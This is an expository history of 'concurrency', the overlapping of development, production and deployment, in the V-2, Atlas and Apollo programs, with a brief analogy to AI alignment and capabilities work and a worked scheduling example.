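# Concurrency in Cold War Missile and Space Programs

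## What concurrency means

Concurrency means deliberately overlapping development, testing, production and deployment, stages that would normally follow one another. The US Air Force gave it that name in the late 1950s, while racing the Soviet Union to build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead more than 5,500 km. The Air Force's first ICBM was Atlas. The Navy's Polaris missile program and NASA's Apollo Moon program also used forms of concurrency.

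Concurrency is attractive because it shortens lead time, the time from the decision to develop a system until operating units receive it. A program that builds its factory and bases and trains its crews while engineers are still testing the design can have everything ready when the tests end. But if a late test reveals a fault, that fault is already in the missiles on the assembly line and perhaps in the bases, and the service has to pay for a retrofit, which means changing units already built or deployed.

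### Fly before you buy

Before the Second World War the Army Air Corps, the forerunner of the Air Force, bought aircraft in a strict order, which the historian Stephen Johnson describes in *The Secret of Apollo*. The Air Corps issued a specification, and a contractor built a prototype, the X-model. The Air Corps tested it and recommended changes. The contractor made the changes in a second prototype, the Y-model, which was close to the version it meant to manufacture. The contractor released production drawings and started on the fleet only after the Air Corps had tested and approved the Y-model. Officers called this "fly before you buy". It is the strict form of sequential development, which means finishing and testing a design before committing to production.

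Money was scarcer than time in those years, and the slow pace required few people. In one branch at Wright Field, the Ohio base that ran aircraft procurement, a colonel and five other officers oversaw six aircraft projects. The slow pace also made planning easier. *History of Concurrency* (1986), a thesis Wayne Foote wrote as an Air Force captain, quotes an account in which making the factory tools alone often took so long that the service could bring in crews, bases and support equipment gradually in the meantime.

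The officers who later abandoned the step-by-step method saw merit in it. Maj. Gen. Osmond Ritland, who commanded the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division, wrote in Air University Quarterly Review's *Aerospace Force in the Sixties* (1960) that the gaps between steps had left time for evaluation and that moving in increments had kept the risks small. But the method was slow. Gen. Bernard Schriever, who ran the division before Ritland, wrote in Air University Quarterly Review (1957) that a weapon took about seven years on average to go from idea to operation.

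In 1951 Schriever, then a colonel, led a study group that reviewed wartime aircraft production. Factories had delivered aircraft to combat units and testers at the same time, so combat units discovered the faults and the service had to ground aircraft for modification. The group thought this was wasteful and dangerous, but it thought the full prewar sequence was too slow for the Korean War emergency. According to Johnson, it proposed a compromise in which manufacturers would skip the X- and Y-models, run the production line slowly at first, and speed it up only after testers had found and removed the design faults.

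### The parts of a missile, and why it cannot come back

Both the prewar routine and the 1951 compromise were meant for aircraft. A ballistic missile runs its engines only for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts along an arc. An intercontinental missile spends about 90 percent of its flight outside the atmosphere.

According to Schriever's *Ballistic Missiles* (1958), the engines must bring the front end of the missile to about 25,000 feet per second (7.6 km per second). In a liquid-fueled rocket such as Atlas, they burn fuel with liquid oxygen, and some of that liquid runs along the chamber walls to keep them from melting. The airframe, made up of the tanks and the structure around them, must be light enough to reach that speed and strong enough to survive the thrust. The guidance system measures the missile's motion and steers it while the engines burn, so that it enters its coasting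 arc on the right course. The nose cone, or re-entry vehicle, protects the warhead, which is the nuclear explosive, from the heat of falling back into the air. Ritland put that heat at 12,000 degrees.

Ritland estimated that only about 20 percent of a complete missile system left the ground. On the ground, a liquid-fueled missile needed a launch pad with a "flame bucket" to take the exhaust, machinery to raise the missile upright, a water cooling system, tanks of fuel and liquid oxygen, a blockhouse for the launch crew, and miles of wiring.

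These parts depend heavily on one another, because a little extra weight at the front of a missile adds far more weight to the rocket behind it. Engineers at the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, the Air Force's technical adviser on the program, found that a blunter nose cone could weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. Johnson recounts that this change cut the design weight of Atlas from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. A launch pad built for the five-engine missile would not have suited the new design.

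Testing a missile also differs from testing an aircraft. A handful of prototype aircraft can make dozens or hundreds of flights each, and mechanics can open them up after they land. A missile flies once and is not recovered for repair. It has no pilot to report what went wrong, and a pilot could hardly have helped, because by Johnson's figures a combustion fault develops in tens of milliseconds and the explosion follows within half a second. Engineers rely afterwards on telemetry, the measurements that the missile radios to the ground, provided that the transmitter survives the shaking.

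Some people concluded that a throwaway weapon could be built cheaply. Ritland recalled them asking why the Air Force should not build it "quick and dirty". He answered that a missile flies only once, leaving no second chance to correct a mistake, so it must be more reliable than an aircraft. Reliability here means the probability that a missile launches when ordered, completes its flight and lands on target. The Air Force could not test-fly the missiles that stood ready for war, so it could only fire a sample of the same type and infer how reliable the rest were.

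Every test therefore uses up a missile, and a test program needs a production line just to supply it. Johnson concludes that "fly before you buy" no longer applied. That is right about producing test missiles, but it goes too far if it covers the rest of the program. Because missiles flew only once, the Air Force had to overlap testing with some manufacturing. It could still have waited until test flights had gone well to manufacture missiles for deployment, dig the bases and train the crews, but it chose to do those things early, for speed.

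### Ritland's and Schriever's definitions

Schriever's 1957 article for Air University Quarterly Review proposed to shorten the normal cycle by "concurrent development, production, and operational actions". The following April, Schriever (1958), in *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, gave the name "concept of concurrency" to a management pattern for pursuing several major lines of work at once. The practice was older than the name. Johnson cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the B-29 bomber as earlier examples. Johnson thinks Schriever needed a term because he was doing in peacetime, with Congress watching, what his predecessors had done in war with less need to explain themselves.

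Ritland's essay gives the fullest definition of concurrency. He listed the stages any weapon goes through: an appraisal of the need, research, a prototype, flight tests, production, and deployment, which includes construction and training. He wrote that concurrency removes none of these stages and only changes when each begins. Flight tests run alongside production, construction starts while the tests are still under way, and crews train during both. He also offered a looser definition, "everybody moving forward with everything, all at once". Elsewhere in the essay, he says that the missile programs skipped prototypes and went straight to the assembly line, which does not quite fit his claim that no stage disappears.

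He insisted that overlapping only some of the stages did not work. The B-36 bomber came off the production line before there was enough ground equipment to make it useful. For the B-47, the Air Force trained men whose enlistments ran out before the aircraft arrived. On Atlas, by contrast, the Air Force was building training facilities and operational bases before the first test missile flew. Ritland credited the method with cutting development to five years from an expected ten or eleven. Schriever put the normal cycle at seven years, which would reduce the saving to two.

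The definition came with two conditions that later users tended to drop. The first was central control. Ritland thought concurrency could never work without a single plan, program and budget under one management, because a delay anywhere in an overlapped schedule disturbs all the rest. The second was importance. Schriever wrote in 1957 that the approach made sense only for a weapon promising enough to be worth the risk, and that he meant no criticism of the normal method.

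That restraint did not last long. Dudley Sharp, who became Secretary of the Air Force in December 1959, suggested extending concurrency to all weapon and support systems, according to a passage by the historian Jacob Neufeld reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020). By about the same time, a group of economists associated with the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, had settled on nearly the opposite rule, that production should not begin until thorough testing is complete. The blog post that reprints Neufeld still gives a reason to favor early production, which is that it is hard to know which designs a factory can make in quantity until the factory tries.

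### Overlap, backups and independent work

Foote counted four meanings of "concurrency" in use by the 1980s. One of them, co-production, has little bearing on the missile programs. People confuse the other three because they all describe work going on at the same time, but they carry different risks.

From here on, "concurrency" means the overlap of dependent stages, the sense Foote adopted for his thesis. One piece of work starts before the result it needs from another is ready, and typically some work has to be redone. Ritland compared it to building a house. The surer the builder is of the floor plan at the outset, the sooner the house is finished, but something unforeseen will almost certainly turn up during construction. The same happened with missile bases, whose plans changed at what seemed the last minute.

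Parallel development means paying for two or more different solutions to the same problem in case one fails. The Air Force did this on a large scale, hiring second contractors for major parts of Atlas and developing a second ICBM, Titan, as a backup for the whole missile. A backup costs money from the start, but it doesn't require planners to guess how an unfinished test will turn out.

Simultaneous independent work is the ordinary case of different teams making different parts. Ritland described Atlas airframes being tested while other people assembled the engines, and nose cones being built alongside the guidance equipment. Problems arise where the parts must fit together. Several European countries built the Europa rocket together in the 1960s, and Johnson reports that when the Germans and Italians first connected their portions, the connecting rings had different diameters. The teams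 are never fully independent, as the Atlas nose cone showed, and work that looks independent on a chart can turn into overlap when one team changes a number that another team was using.

Historians disagree about which of these Schriever had in mind. Acquisition Talk's *Two definitions of weapon systems "concurrency"* presents two of their accounts. Johnson, in an essay separate from his book, says that Schriever's organization developed alternative technical solutions in case any of them failed, and that Schriever coined "concurrency" while looking for a way to explain this parallel development. David Hounshell says the idea was that one can specify a weapon's performance so well in advance that its engineering, design and production can all go forward together. He credits the proposal for the second missile to Frank Collbohm, the president of RAND, rather than to Schriever.

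Schriever's articles support Hounshell's reading of the word. The 1957 article introduces concurrent action as a way to shorten the cycle. On the next page it discusses alternative subsystems under a different name, the "multiple approach", and justifies them as a way to speed up the program, provide competition and make success more certain. The 1958 article also mentions alternate contractors, but not as the meaning of concurrency. Ritland's definition is clearly about overlap. Johnson's book, unlike the essay, also describes concurrency mainly as overlapping stages that used to run in series, though it says that the Air Force used the word for any parallel process and gives the choice of second contractors as one application.

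Still, the term was loose from the start, for a practical reason. Ritland wrote that in 1954 the program had no usable warhead, no guidance system, no suitable engine and no nose cone that had survived re-entry at anything like the required speed. The performance specifications, however, were fixed. Hounshell's version accounts for the fixed requirements but does not cover what happens when a particular engine or nose cone fails to meet them. With bases and crews already on the way, such a failure would have stalled everything, so the program had backups. The two policies went together on Atlas, which helps explain why one word came to cover both, but a program can adopt either without the other.

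### Alignment and capabilities

Two terms from artificial intelligence (AI) also need defining. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Capabilities are what the system can do, whether or not it is aligned. AI companies work on both at the same time and release systems while their alignment methods are still imperfect, which looks much like the overlap of dependent stages. Evidence from the missile and space programs suggests asking which alignment work can safely continue while capabilities advance, and which must be finished first because mistakes could not be repaired later.

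## What the programs inherited from wartime rocketry

When the Air Force gave Atlas its top priority in May 1954, engineers had been flying liquid-fueled rockets for 28 years. The American physicist Robert Goddard launched one at Auburn, Massachusetts, in March 1926 (Neufeld 1990). The credit concurrency deserves for the speed of Atlas depends on how much of the work was finished before the program's phases began to overlap, and a good deal of that earlier work went back to a German weapon, the V-2.

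### The V-2

The German Army's Ordnance branch, which developed weapons, took up rockets as a form of artillery that could outrange the heaviest guns. In late 1932 it recruited Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old engineering student from a Berlin rocket club. Michael Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, describes how the project then grew under the Nazis, limited mainly by secrecy and technical difficulty. A research center opened in May 1937 at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, had already decided that the missile should have an engine with 25 metric tons of thrust and carry a one-ton warhead 270 km.

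In November 1938 the Army's commander in chief ordered a V-2 factory next to the research center, almost four years before any V-2 flew. After the war began, Dornberger got urgent status for the project and in return accepted a deadline of September 1941 for a missile that planners had expected in 1943. Hitler asked why anyone should build a factory for an untested weapon, and Neufeld thinks the question was fair. The program had a partial answer, because flights of a smaller test rocket from 1938 onward suggested that engineers could solve the main problems. Hitler cut the project's steel allowance anyway, and the research side kept taking construction workers from the factory for its own more pressing jobs.

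Dornberger defended the hurry partly by warning, in 1939 and 1940, that other powers, above all the United States, were investing heavily in long-range rockets. He had no intelligence to support this, and no comparable American program existed. According to Neufeld, almost everyone involved seems to have believed him.

A ground test destroyed the first V-2 flight vehicle in March 1942, and launches in June and August failed. On 3 October a V-2 flew 190 km. Hitler approved production before the end of the year, although many more failures followed that winter. The factory was nearly ready when British bombers struck Peenemünde in August 1943, and the program moved assembly to the Mittelwerk, a plant in tunnels near Nordhausen. The new company received a contract for 12,000 missiles, according to the enthusiasts' history *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*. That winter, training launches in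 Poland showed that V-2s tended to break up as they fell back through the air. The Army did not fire one in combat until September 1944.

This was concurrency, and it required many changes. Foote, citing Perry's RAND study *Innovation and Military Requirements* (1967), reports that it took more than 65,000 engineering orders, which are instructions to change a drawing or a part, to make the V-2 operational. German factories built nearly 6,000 V-2s, so the program issued more than ten orders for every missile. That ratio indicates how unsettled the design was when production started, but it is not a count of repairs per missile, since a single order can cover thousands of missiles or only those not yet built.

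Overlapping development and production seems to have gained no time. Dornberger promised the V-2 for 1941, but it arrived in 1944, a year later than the original estimate. The air raid and the move underground explain some of the delay. Neufeld attributes most of it to the difficulty of the technology, and estimates that the fights over priority cost a few months, perhaps a few more. He argues that if the factory had been ready sooner, it would have produced a defective weapon that the Army could not have used at once. The haste also affected the engine, which used eighteen small injectors to spray fuel and oxygen into the chamber. These were an interim solution, and the engineers had no time to replace them with one large injector, which would have been simpler.

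Production also needed workers, and Germany was short of them. In April 1943 the committee that ran V-2 production recommended using concentration-camp prisoners. Dornberger and the factory's managers agreed willingly, without being forced by the SS, which ran the camps. By June one of the factory buildings at Peenemünde held a small camp.

Conditions at Nordhausen were far worse. In *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (2020), Michael Neufeld describes prisoners sleeping in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the first winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they were certain to die. Of the 60,000 people who passed through the camp system, 20,000 to 25,000 died, and Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2. The missile killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side. The rush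 to build it does not fully explain the use of prisoners, because by then the whole German war economy relied on forced labor.

Neufeld's *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (2020) argues that the V-2 came too early, although its admirers often say it came too late to save Germany. The missile could hit nothing smaller than a large urban area, and it carried a ton of conventional explosive. Ballistic missiles became decisive weapons only after they had accurate guidance and nuclear warheads.

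### From Peenemünde to Saturn

The first German rocket specialists reached the United States in September 1945, and the US Army put von Braun's group to work on missiles. The group's first major American weapon was the Redstone, which first flew in 1953. The missile's body and designers clearly traced back to Peenemünde, but its engine came from a different program.

After studying captured V-2s, North American Aviation designed an engine for the Navaho, a supersonic cruise missile that needed a rocket booster to get it up to speed. McCutcheon reports in *The Redstone Engine* that the new engine burned the same propellants as the V-2's, alcohol and liquid oxygen, with half the mass and 34 percent more thrust. North American replaced the V-2's cluster of eighteen small chambers, a compromise the Germans had made to meet their deadline, with a single flat plate full of holes. The company had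 years rather than months to make the change.

The Navaho never went into production, but later missiles used engines derived from its own. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution* traces this development from the Redstone through the larger engine of the Jupiter, the next missile from von Braun's group, to the Air Force's Thor. Rocketdyne, North American's rocket division, also developed the Atlas engines from its Navaho booster work, replacing alcohol with kerosene.

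The first Saturn was largely an assembly of these earlier rockets. Its engines were uprated versions of the Jupiter and Thor engine, and its first stage was a bundle of separate tanks. The tanks were longer than those of the Redstone and Jupiter but had the same diameters. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, this let the builders use tooling they already had and avoid designing new bulkheads and new baffles to stop the propellant sloshing. Von Braun's group moved from the Army to NASA in July 1960, and the first Saturn I flew in October 1961.

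The first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon in July 1969, needed the F-1 engine, which had about 27 times the thrust of the V-2's engine. But many of the same people worked on both rockets. One of them, Arthur Rudolph, had reported in April 1943 on how an aircraft factory used camp prisoners, shortly before the V-2 program adopted the practice. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, he later won awards for his work on the Saturn V, and in 1984 he agreed to give up his US citizenship after a Justice Department investigation.

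### Convair's MX-774

Atlas's engines came from the Navaho line, and its structure came from MX-774, a small project that the military had canceled. In April 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the company later known as Convair to build ten test missiles for MX-774. The design team, led by the Belgian-born engineer Karel Bossart, started with V-2 technology and changed three things.

The V-2 carried its propellant in tanks inside a separate outer shell. Bossart saved a great deal of weight by making the tank wall the body of the missile, in metal so thin that it needed internal pressure to stay rigid. The V-2 steered with vanes in the exhaust, which reduced its thrust somewhat. Bossart swiveled the engines instead. The whole V-2 had to survive the fall to its target, and often did not. Bossart planned for the warhead to separate, so that only the nose would need protection from the heat.

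The Air Force ended the contract in 1947, three months before the first scheduled flight. Convair used leftover contract money and its own funds to launch three test vehicles by December 1948. According to *The Day of the Atlas* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), all three flights failed but returned enough data to support the company's ideas for pressurized tanks, steering and warhead separation. Jacob Neufeld adds that Convair then kept working on all three at its own expense.

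Atlas began when the Air Force returned in January 1951 with a six-month, $500,000 study contract. Over about four years, the Pentagon spent more than $450 million on the Navaho and Snark cruise missiles and $26.2 million on the ICBM. The Navaho money paid for the engine work that Atlas needed most, so the small ICBM budget understates how much preparation was under way.

### What was still missing, and what the hydrogen bomb changed

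The 1951 study asked for a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles (about 9,300 km) with a circular error probable of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the warheads should land within 1,500 feet of the target. Nobody could build such a missile. Foote lists three obstacles from the late 1940s: warheads were too heavy for existing engines, guidance was too inaccurate, and no nose cone material could survive re-entry.

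The accuracy requirement was severe because small speed errors grow over a long flight. By a common rule of thumb, an ICBM that is one foot per second too fast or too slow when its engines stop will miss by about one nautical mile. Landing within 1,500 feet therefore meant controlling a speed of roughly 25,000 feet per second to within about a quarter of a foot per second, or one part in 100,000.

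Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, eased both the weight and the accuracy problems. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a thermonuclear weapon uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones and releases much more energy for its weight. The United States tested its first full-scale device in the Pacific in November 1952. It proved that the physics worked, but with its refrigeration equipment it weighed about 80 tons, far too much for a missile. The Operation Castle tests of March to May 1954 used a solid fuel that needed no refrigeration. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the tests showed warheads could weigh as little as 1,500 pounds, less than a fifth of the 1951 figure.

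A lighter warhead allowed a smaller rocket. The magazine attributes the cut in Atlas's engines to the lighter warhead, while Johnson attributes it to the blunter nose cone. Both explanations can be true, since both changes took weight off the front of the missile.

A more powerful warhead also allowed a larger miss. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield, so fifty times the yield extends that distance about 3.7 times. In early 1954 the Air Force's advisers proposed relaxing the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles, which is eight to twelve times looser. The larger blast explains only part of that change, so the old requirement must also have been stricter than an attack on a city needed. The new requirement was an accuracy of about one part in 10,000, which guidance engineers had a realistic chance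 of achieving.

A committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended going ahead with Atlas in February 1954, a month before the Castle tests began, based on forecasts that a light warhead would work. The Air Force waited until May to give Atlas its top priority, when the tests were ending and had confirmed the forecasts.

The hydrogen bomb helped much less with the nose cone. A V-2 reached about 3,400 miles per hour, and an ICBM reaches about 17,000. Five times the speed means 25 times the energy per pound, most of which turns into heat in the surrounding air during re-entry, and the V-2 had broken up even at the lower speed. Bair, in an Air Force officer's thesis on the early ICBMs, concludes that thermonuclear weapons helped but that no single breakthrough made the missile possible. That seems more accurate than a 1958 magazine account, quoted by Foote, that put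 the ICBM "well within the range of the existing state of the art" after the thermonuclear breakthrough. The magazine's account is too generous, because the program still lacked a proven nose cone and guidance system.

### How much urgency compressed

| Date | Step | Full years since 1926 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1926 | Goddard launches a liquid-fueled rocket | 0 |
| Late 1932 | German Army recruits von Braun | 6 |
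| October 1942 | First successful V-2 flight | 16 |
| April 1946 | Convair's MX-774 contract | 20 |
| January 1951 | Atlas study begins | 24 |
| May 1954 | Atlas becomes the Air Force's top priority | 28 |
| December 1957 | First successful Atlas test flight | 31 |
| October 1959 | First three Atlas missiles go on alert | 33 |
| July 1969 | Moon landing | 43 |

The Atlas program used concurrency for five and a half years, from May 1954 to October 1959, about a sixth of the time from Goddard's flight to a deployed ICBM. Judging by these dates alone, concurrency shortened only the last stage of a long process, because nobody was applying it to an ICBM before 1954.

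Michael Neufeld made the case for a larger effect in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), telling the National WWII Museum that the V-2 brought forward the ICBM and the space launcher "by as much as a decade". If he is right, military urgency sped up the whole field, but mostly through money and a large permanent laboratory that were both in place before the war. Building the factory early and setting impossible deadlines, the parts of the V-2 program that resemble concurrency, led to a factory that was ready before its missile and an engine that the Americans had to redesign. Spending early on the hardest components seems to have saved time in a way that overlapping production could not.

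The years from 1947 to 1951 are harder to judge, because the United States did so little on ICBMs. Some historians blame Air Force generals who preferred bombers, while others think the heavy warhead and the technical difficulties were reason enough to wait. If the generals were the cause, urgency in 1947 might have brought Atlas forward by several years. The Soviet R-7 suggests that an earlier ICBM was at least physically possible. Its designers built a much larger rocket around a warhead of several tons, and it flew its full course in August 1957, four months before the first successful Atlas flight. But the R-7 was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed only a handful, which suggests that a light warhead was necessary only for an ICBM of practical size.

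"Last stage" also understates the work done after 1954. Engineers still had to do research to develop a working guidance system and nose cone for Atlas while contractors prepared to manufacture the missile. They already had a tested engine family, a structure that had flown, and the experience of many explosions. Johnson explains that this experience was hard to gain quickly because combustion inside a rocket engine is so irregular that mathematical analysis gave little help, and engineers had to find workable shapes for chambers and nozzles by trial and error. They still worked this way on the Saturn engines, when von Braun's team set off small bombs in the exhaust to make sure that the combustion would become stable again.

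The Moon landing followed the same pattern. NASA ordered the F-1, the program's largest engine, in January 1959, more than two years before President Kennedy set the goal of a landing by the end of the decade. Work on the engine was already well along when he set that goal.

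## How Atlas overlapped development, production and base construction

### The Teapot committee

In 1953 the Air Force was developing Atlas so slowly that it expected a working missile in about 1965. Trevor Gardner, an electronics executive who had just become the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development, thought that was much too late. That October he set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers, under John von Neumann, to review the long-range missiles. It was officially the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, but historians usually call it by its code name, Teapot.

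According to Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, Gardner stacked the committee with scholars and businessmen who already favored ballistic missiles, so it was likely to reach the conclusion he wanted. An analysis by Bruno Augenstein, a RAND physicist, is better evidence that Atlas was feasible. According to Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Augenstein finished this similar study in November 1953 and briefed the committee in December. The two studies were therefore not fully independent, but Augenstein had reached his conclusions first. He thought Atlas could be ready before 1960 with more money and a higher priority.

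The committee knew very little about Soviet missiles, and in its report of 10 February 1954 it wrote only that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out". Von Neumann had wanted stronger wording and added a personal statement of concern. The worry turned out to be reasonable, because the Soviet Union approved its own ICBM that spring.

The committee made three main recommendations, according to a list Foote quotes. The first was that private research laboratories and industrial firms should develop the missile jointly. The second was that a semi-autonomous agency should have full responsibility for running the program day to day. The third was concurrent scheduling, in which the phases of development would overlap according to a detailed plan.

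Gainor's account of the report supports the second item and leaves the third in doubt. He says the committee asked for a lighter warhead, looser accuracy requirements, a "radical reorganization" that went beyond Convair, and a new agency that could have missiles ready in six to eight years. He does not mention overlap in his summary. The word "concurrency" dates only from 1958, so a later writer may have credited the committee with a policy that the program worked out as it went along.

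Gardner turned the report into a plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years. The Air Force's senior commanders endorsed it, partly because they feared that the Army would take over ICBMs if they refused. The Secretary of the Air Force ordered them to proceed on 19 March 1954, and the program received top priority on 14 May.

### Schriever's authority

The new agency, the Western Development Division, opened in a former Catholic school in Inglewood, near the Los Angeles airport. Schriever took command on 2 August 1954. He first had to choose who would direct the engineering (Johnson 2002, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*).

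The Air Force would normally have hired Convair as prime contractor and let it design the missile and choose the other suppliers. Schriever thought Convair was keeping too much for itself, including guidance and electronics, where it had little experience. He hired separate companies for the major parts and gave Ramo-Wooldridge the job of making the parts fit together. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers could issue binding technical directives to the other contractors.

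The aircraft industry understandably objected to this arrangement. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded their company only in 1953. Both men had taken part in the Teapot committee, and their company had done its staff work. The committee then recommended putting a highly competent group of scientists and engineers in charge of the technical side, and Ramo-Wooldridge got the contract. In February 1955 the Air Force barred the company from manufacturing hardware, which partly answered the objection.

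Convair and its allies also argued that Atlas was ready for production engineering and that Schriever's scientists were delaying it with endless studies. RAND's president, Collbohm, agreed. But the studies produced the blunter nose cone, which cut the missile's design weight by nearly half. If Schriever had followed Collbohm's advice, Convair would have tooled its factory for a much larger missile than the program needed. Atlas later became famous for overlapping its phases, but the program spent its first months on analysis before settling on the missile's size.

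Schriever next challenged the approval process. In September 1955 he showed Gardner that the program needed 38 approvals or concurrences from offices in the Air Force and the Defense Department. A Pentagon committee found that officials took an average of 251 days to issue an industrial facility contract after receiving the requirements. Gardner and Schriever arranged for a study group under Hyde Gillette, a Defense Department budget official. Schriever later admitted that they had "loaded" it with people who would come up with the right answers.

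The Secretary of Defense approved the resulting Gillette Procedures on 8 November 1955. From then on Schriever submitted one development plan a year to a single committee in the Secretary's office, and the Air Force commands could advise him but not change his program. By 1958 a facility contract took 43 days.

An overlapped schedule needs this kind of speed because a delay anywhere disturbs everything else. An eight-month wait for a building contract could use up much of the time the overlap was meant to save. To track progress, Schriever's contractors filled out weekly and monthly status reports. On one Saturday a month, which the staff called "Black Saturday", managers had to disclose their problems and leave with someone assigned to each.

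Schriever's independence had limits. Foote reports that the Air Force rejected Gardner's proposal for a separate financial account, so contracts above $350,000 still needed the usual approvals. Foote does not date this, and it may describe the period before the Gillette Procedures. Richard Hallion, then the Air Force Historian, writes in the foreword to Johnson's book that bypassing the red tape also removed some necessary checks, which led to failed test flights and cost overruns.

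### Starting work before anything was settled

The program used three main methods to start work early, and each meant making commitments before the information normally needed for them was available.

The first was the letter contract, a short agreement that lets a company start work before the full terms are negotiated. North American Aviation received one for the Atlas engines in October 1954, and Convair one for the airframe and final assembly in January 1955. Foote reports that in most cases the program took no more than ninety days to go from stating a requirement to notifying the winning company. The company could then start work under a letter contract.

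This caused contract problems about a year later. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings rather than issue formal directives. The contractors changed their designs after these conversations, but many of the changes never reached the contracts. When the Air Force's procurement officers began negotiating final terms, they found that the official record did not match the work the companies were doing. According to Johnson, the cost overruns were larger than any funding the Air Force had or planned. A committee concluded in June 1956 that "almost everyone concerned had been more interested in getting his work done fast" than in following regulations. As a remedy, officials were holding a contract meeting immediately after every technical meeting by January 1957.

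The second method was to build test missiles with production tools. Under Schriever's rule of "no dead-end testing", engineers would test a component only in the form that the production missile would use, and contractors would make it from production drawings on the production line. The factories got early practice, and flight results applied directly to the missiles the Air Force would deploy. But when a test exposed a bad design, the contractor might have to change its tools as well as its drawings.

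Schriever made one exception to the rule against dead-end tests. Lockheed built the X-17, a rocket nobody intended to deploy, only to test nose cones at re-entry speeds. A small test rocket was the quickest way to learn about the nose cone without using up an Atlas. Foote remarks that nobody stopped to ask whether the X-17 was compatible with concurrency.

The third method was to prepare bases and crews before the missile flew. In December 1954 the division began meeting with the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would operate the missiles, and it hired RAND and outside consultants to study how an ICBM unit would work. In March 1955 a team under Schriever's technical deputy, Col. Charles Terhune, began writing the design criteria for launch and support facilities. A directive of 28 December 1955, almost eighteen months before the first flight, set a target of 120 missiles on three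 bases by January 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*.

This made work difficult for the people planning spare parts and staffing. The Air Materiel Command, which handled the Air Force's purchasing and supply, complained that Schriever's office would not give it the data it needed. Schriever's office replied that the command wasn't interested. Brig. Gen. Ben Funk, then a planner for the command, pointed out that Schriever's organization lacked the usual channels for passing on such information. The two sides did not make a serious effort to exchange plans until the summer of 1955. Schriever had gained speed by bypassing the established offices, but they still had work to do before the missiles could go on duty.

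### The timetable and the scale

| Date | Months after May 1954 | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1954 | 0 | Atlas becomes the Air Force's top priority |
| August 1954 | 3 | Schriever takes command |
| October 1954 | 5 | Letter contract for the engines |
| January 1955 | 8 | Letter contract for the airframe |
| March 1955 | 10 | Work begins on design criteria for facilities |
| September 1955 | 16 | ICBMs have the President's backing as the top defense priority |
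| November 1955 | 18 | Gillette Procedures |
| December 1955 | 19 | Target of 120 missiles on three bases |
| 11 June 1957 | 37 | First test flight, a failure |
| December 1957 | 43 | First successful test flight |
| 31 October 1959 | 65 | First three missiles on alert |

Nuclear-armed Atlas missiles went on alert at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at the end of October 1959. But Bair dates the first alert to September, the month a Strategic Air Command crew first launched an Atlas and the Air Force declared the missile operational.

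Atlas first went on alert 28 months after its first flight. If the Air Force had waited for the first successful flight before designing bases or setting up a production line, it would have had 22 months to do both and meet the same date. This is the best single indication that committing early to bases and production saved time.

By June 1957 Schriever's program offices had only 46 people, according to Foote, not counting Ramo-Wooldridge and all the contractors. The Atlas, Titan and Thor missiles together soon cost more than $1 billion a year, while the entire Manhattan Project had cost $2 billion. Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, puts the bill for all the Air Force's ballistic missiles at about $17 billion over ten years. That is more than eleven times Gardner's original plan, which covered only one missile.

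The directive of December 1955 set a target of 120 missiles by January 1960. If the factories had begun building missiles for deployment only after the first flight, they would have had to deliver about four a month to meet it, in addition to the missiles used in the test program. Production therefore had to start earlier, or the target had to be relaxed.

The program missed its target, with only three missiles on alert two months before the deadline. Atlas looks fast compared with the committee's forecast of six to eight years, but very late by the program's own schedule. Funding cuts were part of the reason for the shortfall. The National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs* describes a $200 million cut to the ballistic missile program in 1957. In July of that year, only weeks after the first Atlas flight failed, the government reduced missile deliveries, lowered overtime rates and delayed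 payments to contractors. Bair argues that the launch of Sputnik that October could not speed up the ICBM because the program was already working at maximum effort, but he also mentions that its funding had fallen by a fifth just before.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a missile needs 24 months of design and ground testing, 24 months of flight tests, 18 months to produce the missiles for deployment, 24 months to build the bases and 12 months to train the crews. The table gives the months in which each stage starts and ends under three plans.

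| Stage | One stage at a time | Finish tests, then build | Overlapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and ground tests | 0–24 | 0–24 | 0–24 |
| Flight tests | 24–48 | 24–48 | 24–48 |
| Production | 48–66 | 48–66 | 30–48 |
| Base construction | 66–90 | 48–72 | 24–48 |
| Crew training | 90–102 | 72–84 | 42–54 |
| Ready | Month 102 | Month 84 | Month 54 |

The overlapped plan is 48 months faster than doing one stage at a time, but only 30 of those months come from overlapping development with production and base construction. The other 18 come from building the missiles and the bases at the same time, which a cautious manager could do after the tests with no extra risk, since neither job needs results from the other. Comparing concurrency with a strictly one-at-a-time schedule therefore overstates the time concurrency saves.

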